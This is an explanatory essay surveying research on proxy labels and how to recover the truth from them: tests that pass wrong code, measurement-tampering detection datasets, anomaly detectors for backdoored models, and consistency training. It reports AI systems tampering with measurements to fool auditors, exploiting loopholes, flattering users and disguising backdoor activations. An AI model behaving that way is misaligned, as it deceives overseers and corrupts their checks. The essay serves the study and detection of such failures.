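The audit was poorly suited to finding the opposite error, wrong code that passes, because problems with lax tests would mostly have looked solved. But wherever a problem began with a bug, the faulty code had passed the regression tests, so the benchmark itself contains many examples. The maths library SymPy had a function for solving equations such as $x^5 \equiv 289 \pmod{17}$ that left out zero, which is a solution because 289 is 17 × 17. Django, a web framework, accepted usernames that ended in a line break. These cases show that wrong code can pass a serious project's tests, but not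 how often it does, since the benchmark collects only faults that someone noticed and reported. Roger and colleagues built one of their datasets around functions that pass a few tests without being correct.

How far one can trust a pass also depends on the difficulty of the problem. Suppose correct programs always pass, a share *c* of a model's attempts are correct, and a share *w* of the wrong ones pass anyway. Then

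$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{c}{c+(1-c)\,w}$$

Suppose all correct code passes the tests, and so does a share *w* = 20% of incorrect code. If half of the attempts at a problem are correct, an attempt that passes has an 83% chance of being correct. If only 5% are correct, that chance falls to 21%. A pass is therefore a much less reliable label on hard problems, where accurate labels are most useful for training.

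### Finding the gap, and what optimisation does to it

| Label | Independent evidence of the truth | What it took | Did optimising for the label widen the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health costs | Diagnoses and test results | Access to existing records | Not measured |
| Human preferences | Mainly questions with checkable answers | New test questions, or a model standing in for people | Yes, in experiments |
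| Passing tests | Review by engineers | At least 828 expert reviews in the 2026 audit alone | Probably |

The health records were the easiest way to check the labels against the truth, but outsiders could rarely have used them this way because companies usually keep such algorithms private. Obermeyer and colleagues had unusual access to one algorithm's inputs, scores and objective. Expert review of code took more work and was less reliable. Before releasing SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts examine each of 1,699 problems, yet all the faults found in the later audit had passed that screening.

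Optimisation probably does more harm when a model can create its own cases. The health algorithm ranked a fixed set of patients and could not invent one who looked expensive. A chatbot can keep producing new answers, so it can find the kinds that a reward model overrates. Coding models can also produce answers that tests overrate. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered nearly impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the request didn't explicitly call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. Recalling the original fix therefore helped it pass. However, this is evidence about exposure to the answers and doesn't measure what happens when developers train a model directly against faulty tests.

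When no direct record of the truth exists, a second measurement can help if its errors have a different cause. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues, 2026) proposes using sensor readings to correct official disaster-loss figures, which depend partly on how well each county collects its data. Blood tests played a similar role in the health study, since a patient's blood sugar doesn't depend on their medical bill. Such a measurement is harder to find for a chatbot's answers, because a second language model that judges them may have learned the same preference for length or agreement.

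## How well has the truth been recovered from proxy labels?

The impossibility theorems imply that feedback on answers alone cannot guarantee honesty, but a method can still succeed if it has another source of information. Roger and colleagues tested this most directly, using four datasets in which a known share of the labels record only the proxy. The methods had to find the wrong labels without seeing the true ones.

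### A diamond in a vault

The simplest dataset consists of short Python programs based on Christiano and colleagues' imaginary vault. Each program starts with a list, called the vault, that contains a diamond. Two blocks of code then change the list, one for a protector and one for a robber. The truth is whether the diamond is still there at the end. Three measurements serve as indirect evidence of this: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond".

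If the diamond is there, all three measurements are almost always positive. But in some programs, all three are positive even though the diamond is gone. Roger and colleagues call these cases *fake positives*, and they call the cases where the diamond is present *real positives*.

| Part of the training set | Measurements | Diamond | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | All positive | Present | 2,500 |
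| Trusted | All negative | Gone | 2,500 |
| Untrusted, real positives | All positive | Present | 8,000 |
| Untrusted, fake positives | All positive | Gone | 2,000 |
| Untrusted | All negative | Gone | 7,000 |
| Untrusted | Mixed | Almost always gone | 3,000 |

The training label is positive only if all three measurements are. A classifier that predicted the measurements perfectly would therefore match all 25,000 labels, while one that always gave the truth would disagree with about 2,000 of them (8%). Waterbirds with background labels poses the same problem, but here the developers also know that the 5,000 trusted labels are correct, because those programs use only simple actions that never produce fake positives. They also have three measurements for each program instead of one.

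The score is the AUROC for distinguishing real positives from fake ones. Both kinds have the same label, so a detector that learned only the label would score 0.5. The researchers used true labels to calculate the scores and to train a classifier that served as a ceiling. They also used the true labels to decide which methods to feature in the paper, so the published results may slightly overstate how well the methods work.

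### How the detectors work

Most of the detectors start from a language model fine-tuned to predict the measurements. For the diamond programs, a model with 350 million parameters was enough. Keeping track of the diamond helps such a model make its predictions, because the diamond's presence usually determines all three measurements. The model's activations may therefore encode whether the diamond is present, even though its outputs predict only the measurements.

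The simplest methods served as baselines. One trains a classifier on the trusted set alone, although the truth and the measurements fit those labels equally well. Another uses the trusted set to fit only a new probe on top of the measurement predictor, much as deep feature reweighting does. A third uses the measurement predictor's confidence, which helps if that confidence is lower on fake positives.

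A more specific method uses inconsistent measurements to detect tampering. When some measurements are positive and others negative, something has probably interfered with them. The method trains a probe to tell the 3,000 mixed examples from the 5,000 trusted ones, then applies it to examples where all the measurements are positive. This works if successful and failed tampering produce similar activations in the model.

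Another method detects unusual examples by training a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, without labels showing which of the untrusted ones are fake. Since 8,000 of the 10,000 untrusted positives are real, the method can succeed only if the fake ones look less like the trusted examples than the real ones do.

Another method erases the measurements from the activations before looking for the truth. It takes the average activation on untrusted examples with all measurements positive, subtracts the average on the other untrusted examples, and projects out the resulting direction, as in concept ablation fine-tuning. This removes the information a linear probe could use to predict the combined label. The method then trains a new probe on what is left, using the trusted set. The projection may also remove some information about the diamond, because most of the examples with all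 measurements positive are real positives.

The last method, *exclusion fine-tuning*, leaves selected labels out of training. The model still learns to predict each measurement on every example, but it learns the combined label only from trusted examples and from untrusted ones with at least one negative measurement. It therefore never learns from a fake positive that a missing diamond counts as present.

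### Results on the diamond programs

The inconsistency probe had an AUROC of 0.93, the strangeness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Erasing the measurement direction also beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about how these methods compare with the classifier trained on true labels. They say that no method comes close to it when describing the results, but that the best methods nearly match it in their summary and discussion. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the inconsistency probe scored at most 0.07 below that classifier.

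An AUROC of 0.93 would be useful for cleaning up training data. If the scores of real and fake positives follow normal curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 95% of the fakes would also reject about a third of the real positives. Among the 10,000 untrusted positives, it would leave about 5,400 real and 100 fake, cutting the share of fakes from 20% to about 2%. Those 100 fakes would still be too many where a single missed case could be disastrous.

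Developers would also have to set the threshold without true labels. Roger and colleagues did this by fitting two overlapping normal curves to the scores, one for each kind of positive. They aimed to let 5% of the fake positives through, and the inconsistency probe let through 3.8% and the strangeness probe 3.5%. However, their test set was easier than the training data in that it left out programs where the diamond was present but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. These programs made up half of the generated data.

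The detectors may not have worked for the intended reasons. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, the results hardly changed, so the model seems to have relied mostly on recurring patterns in the programs and not on what it had learned about Python. Exclusion fine-tuning was meant to preserve the model's calculations about the diamond while its use of signs of tampering faded. But dropping all the untrusted positives from training did about as well, with an AUROC of 0.90. This removes every wrong label, along with 8,000 correct ones, so training no longer penalises correct predictions.

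### Results on the other three datasets

| Dataset | Truth | Measurements | Fake positives in training | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs | The diamond is still in the vault | Three properties of the vault | 2,000 (8%) | Much better than the baselines |
| Stories | An AI reaches its profit target | What an auditor would find in three checks | About 500 (13%) | Better than the baselines, far from the ceiling |
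| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three features of a rewritten version | About 110 (2%) | Better than the baselines, below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | Results of five to ten tests | About 5,100 (4.5%) | No better than the baselines |

In each story, an AI describes its plan for making a certain amount of money. GPT-4 wrote the stories and labelled them by judging whether the money would really be in the account and what an auditor would conclude. A classifier trained on the true labels was almost perfect. The inconsistency probe was the best of the detectors but did far worse than that classifier, and exclusion fine-tuning failed. Probes fitted to the trusted set scored well below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate fake positives above real ones. The trusted stories were all in very simple English, so what the probes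 learned from them evidently generalised in the wrong direction.

The inconsistency probe stopped working when Roger and colleagues added a note to each story about whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. It had apparently learned another proxy, whether someone would notice tampering, instead of whether there was any. The two match in the probe's training data, because all the mixed examples contain visible evidence, but differ when tampering succeeds. Training the whole model to detect inconsistency, without first teaching it to predict the measurements, raised some versions to between 0.90 and 0.95.

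The text-properties task is more artificial. Each example lists several conditions and the changes to make to a text if it meets them. The truth is whether the text meets the last condition, but other conditions can trigger similar changes and make all three measurements positive. The inconsistency probe did notably better than the baselines here, and the strangeness probe also beat them.

None of the methods significantly beat the simplest baselines on function correctness, although this dataset is the closest to a problem that developers already have. One reason is that the task was hard for the model, which had 2 billion parameters and predicted test results with an AUROC of only about 0.8. Another is that mixed results have a different meaning in this dataset, where a program that passes some tests and fails others is usually wrong. These mixed examples therefore provide little information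 about wrong programs that pass every test.

To fill in what the proxy labels leave out, the inconsistency probe relies on the assumption that failed tampering leaves evidence and resembles successful tampering. The four datasets test this fairly well. Roger and colleagues judge that the diamond programs and stories have such evidence and that the other two datasets do not, which roughly matches where the probe did best. They did not test a system that learns to avoid the detector. Their examples were fixed in advance, but a model trained against a detector could keep producing new ones, as chatbots do when trained against reward models.

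### Flagging answers that a model produces in an unusual way

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* needs only trusted examples and a model to inspect. It flags an answer if the model's internal activity differs from its activity on the trusted examples. The hope is that a model uses a different process to produce wrong answers than right ones, even when a person could not tell which answers are wrong.

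Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned both models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The trusted set had only easy questions with Alice-type names. The detectors then had to pick out the Bob-type questions from a test set of hard questions with new names of both types.

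A typical detector measures how far the model's activations *h* are from their average μ on the trusted set:

$$D(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

Σ is the covariance of the trusted activations, so a deviation counts more in directions where those activations vary little. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (five tasks) | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
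| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Natural language inference | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The best detectors scored about 1.0 on most of the arithmetic tasks. Llama had not learned to use the faulty rules for hemispheres, inference or science questions, so there was nothing to detect and its low scores on those three tasks are not real failures. It had learned the faulty rules for populations and sentiment, but detection was still near chance. Combining detectors would probably help little, since most activation-based detectors ranked the tasks almost identically.

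Even the high scores may overstate how well these methods find wrong answers. On modular addition, Mistral had not learned to answer differently for the two types of name, yet the average AUROC was 0.88. Many detectors also did about as well on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer. They seem to have recognised the type of name, or the mode it put the model in, as much as the error. Detectors could succeed in an earlier version by recognising "Alice", so Johnston and colleagues added the extra names, which made most tasks harder.

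Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. They make many small random changes to a trained model's weights and record how the loss on each example rises and falls. Two examples that depend on the same internal machinery should respond in similar ways. With *T* for the trusted set and *w* for the changing weights, the basic score for a new input *x* is

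$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z\in T}\operatorname{corr}_w\big(\ell(z;w),\,\ell(x;w)\big)$$

The method calculates each loss against the model's own original answer, so it needs no true label for *x*. A low score suggests that the trusted examples do not explain the answer.

A version of this method that compares all the test examples at once had an AUROC of 1.0 on quirky addition. This is only limited evidence for the method, because the trusted and test questions were equally hard, and simpler detectors had already reached 1.0 on addition with easy trusted questions and hard test ones. The stronger results are for *backdoors*, hidden triggers that someone has trained into a model to make it misbehave. When the trigger was a user's occupation, which the model had to infer from a biography, the method scored 0.98 and the best activation-based detector scored 0.76. On another model,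 which had a simpler trigger (a fixed tag in the prompt) but had learned to disguise its activations, the method scored 1.00 and the best activation-based detector scored 0.91. The method takes about 12 seconds per example on a model with 2 billion parameters, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the older detectors.

Keenan and colleagues assume that the model answered the trusted examples correctly and used its normal process to do so. They partly tested this assumption with an image model by putting backdoored examples into the trusted set. With 5% contamination, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the basic score and from 1.00 to 0.88 for another version.

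Neither study tested a model that uses the proxy on every example. A Waterbirds classifier that looks only at the background processes a gull in a forest the same way as a sparrow in a forest, so when it misclassifies the gull, there is no unusual process for anomaly detection to find. The same would be true of a reporter that always worked out what a person would believe. Anomaly detection is more promising for a measurement predictor, which may predict three positive measurements in one program because the diamond is there and in another because of tampering.

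### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

A model might also do better than its labels without any detector. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this under the name *weak-to-strong generalisation*. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, then compared its answers with the truth. Their measure was the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

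$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when trained on true labels. If the teacher scored 60%, the student scored 70% and the ceiling was 80%, the student would have recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. Students generally did better than their teachers. GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks after training with an extra loss term that encouraged it to stay confident when it disagreed with a label.

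Pretraining supplies the missing information. The method assumes that the student already has most of the knowledge it needs, and that the truth is easier for it to learn than the teacher's mistakes. The experiments test this with the mistakes of small language models. Some of those mistakes are probably erratic, and so closer to random label errors than to background labels. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that human errors might be easier for a future model to imitate. The diamond programs are a harder test because their wrong labels follow from the code. On these programs, relying on the measurement predictor's own confidence did worse than using the specialised detectors.

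### Training a model to agree with itself

*Consistency training* uses the model's own outputs as labels. A developer might have the model answer a question several times and train it on the answer it is most confident in, or train it to give the same answer with and without a misleading hint. This favours the truth if the model's right answers are more stable than its wrong ones.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested that assumption in open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained a fault into each model, applied one of seven consistency methods, and measured whether the fault became more or less common.

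| Fault | Runs | Runs in which the fault decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after training on narrow bad advice | 160 | 72% |
| Exploiting loopholes in a task | 175 | 63% |
| Relying on a spurious correlation | 173 | 50% |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 174 | 25% |

In each training example, a user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. The user was always right, so the examples fitted both "confirm correct answers" and "confirm every answer". Many models learned to confirm every answer, and consistency training usually made this worse. Consistency training that matched the model's activations with and without a hint raised the rate of wrong confirmations by an average of 18.8 percentage points.

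In a control experiment, Africa and Mani trained models on a single answer to each question, with no scoring or selection, and agreement with wrong answers hardly changed. So the consistency step itself, and not just training on the model's own text, seems to have entrenched the error. Their explanation is that flattery is a stable habit, while exploiting loopholes takes many different forms. In support, they found that two models of different sizes produced much more similar labels for flattery than for loopholes.

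The spurious correlation came from restaurant reviews that mentioned the ambiance. These tended to have certain ratings during training and different ones in the test. Methods that generated new labels changed the models' reliance on this correlation by less than four points on average. This would be expected if a model applied the proxy as consistently as it would apply the truth.

The increase in flattery also depended on the starting model. It averaged 19.8 points in the Llama base models but was close to zero in the versions already trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani note that earlier researchers had better results with models that usually answered correctly without a hint. Consistency training can therefore spread a correct answer from one version of a question to another, but it cannot show which answer is correct.

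### Measurements that the error does not affect

The most explicit source of outside information is a second measurement. Vishnubhatla and colleagues, for example, use changes in land cover seen by satellite to correct counties' estimates of property damage from disasters. They assume that a reported figure is either the true value or the true value plus a fixed error α, and that the second measurement depends on the true situation but not on the error.

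1. Train a network to summarise each case from the auxiliary measurements and background information, without the reported figure.
2. Train a second network to explain the rest of the reported figure, and use it to sort the cases into those with the error and those without it.
3. Match each case that has the error with the *K* most similar cases that do not, and average the differences:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\Big(Y_i-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j\in N(i)}Y_j\Big)$$

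Here *B* is the set of cases with the error, $Y_i$ the reported figure and *N*(*i*) the matched cases. The researchers tested the method by adding known errors to simulated data and to data from two real trials, one of health insurance in Oregon and one of job training. The table gives the range of average estimates across settings.

| True error | Simulated data, 10,000 cases | Health insurance trial | Job training trial |
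|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.7 to 1.9 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.9 to 4.8 | 4.3 to 4.4 | 3.3 to 3.8 |
| 10 | 7.9 to 9.2 | 7.5 to 7.8 | 6.5 to 7.6 |

In the health insurance results, the method estimated the largest error at about three quarters of its true size and overestimated the smallest by at least 69%. Vishnubhatla and colleagues describe these results as accurate, which is too generous. Still, subtracting the estimates would remove most of a large error, and the method doesn't need the true value for any case.

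None of the experiments tested the main assumption, which is that the errors do not affect the auxiliary measurements, such as blood pressure or earlier earnings. The researchers added the errors to the trial data themselves, so the errors could not have affected those measurements. If the same error did affect an auxiliary measurement, the first network could treat it as part of the true situation, and the method would underestimate the error. Nobody knows the true values of the real disaster losses, so the corrections to them could not be checked. The paper's text ranks floods as the type of disaster with the largest reporting errors, but its chart caption ranks wildfires first.
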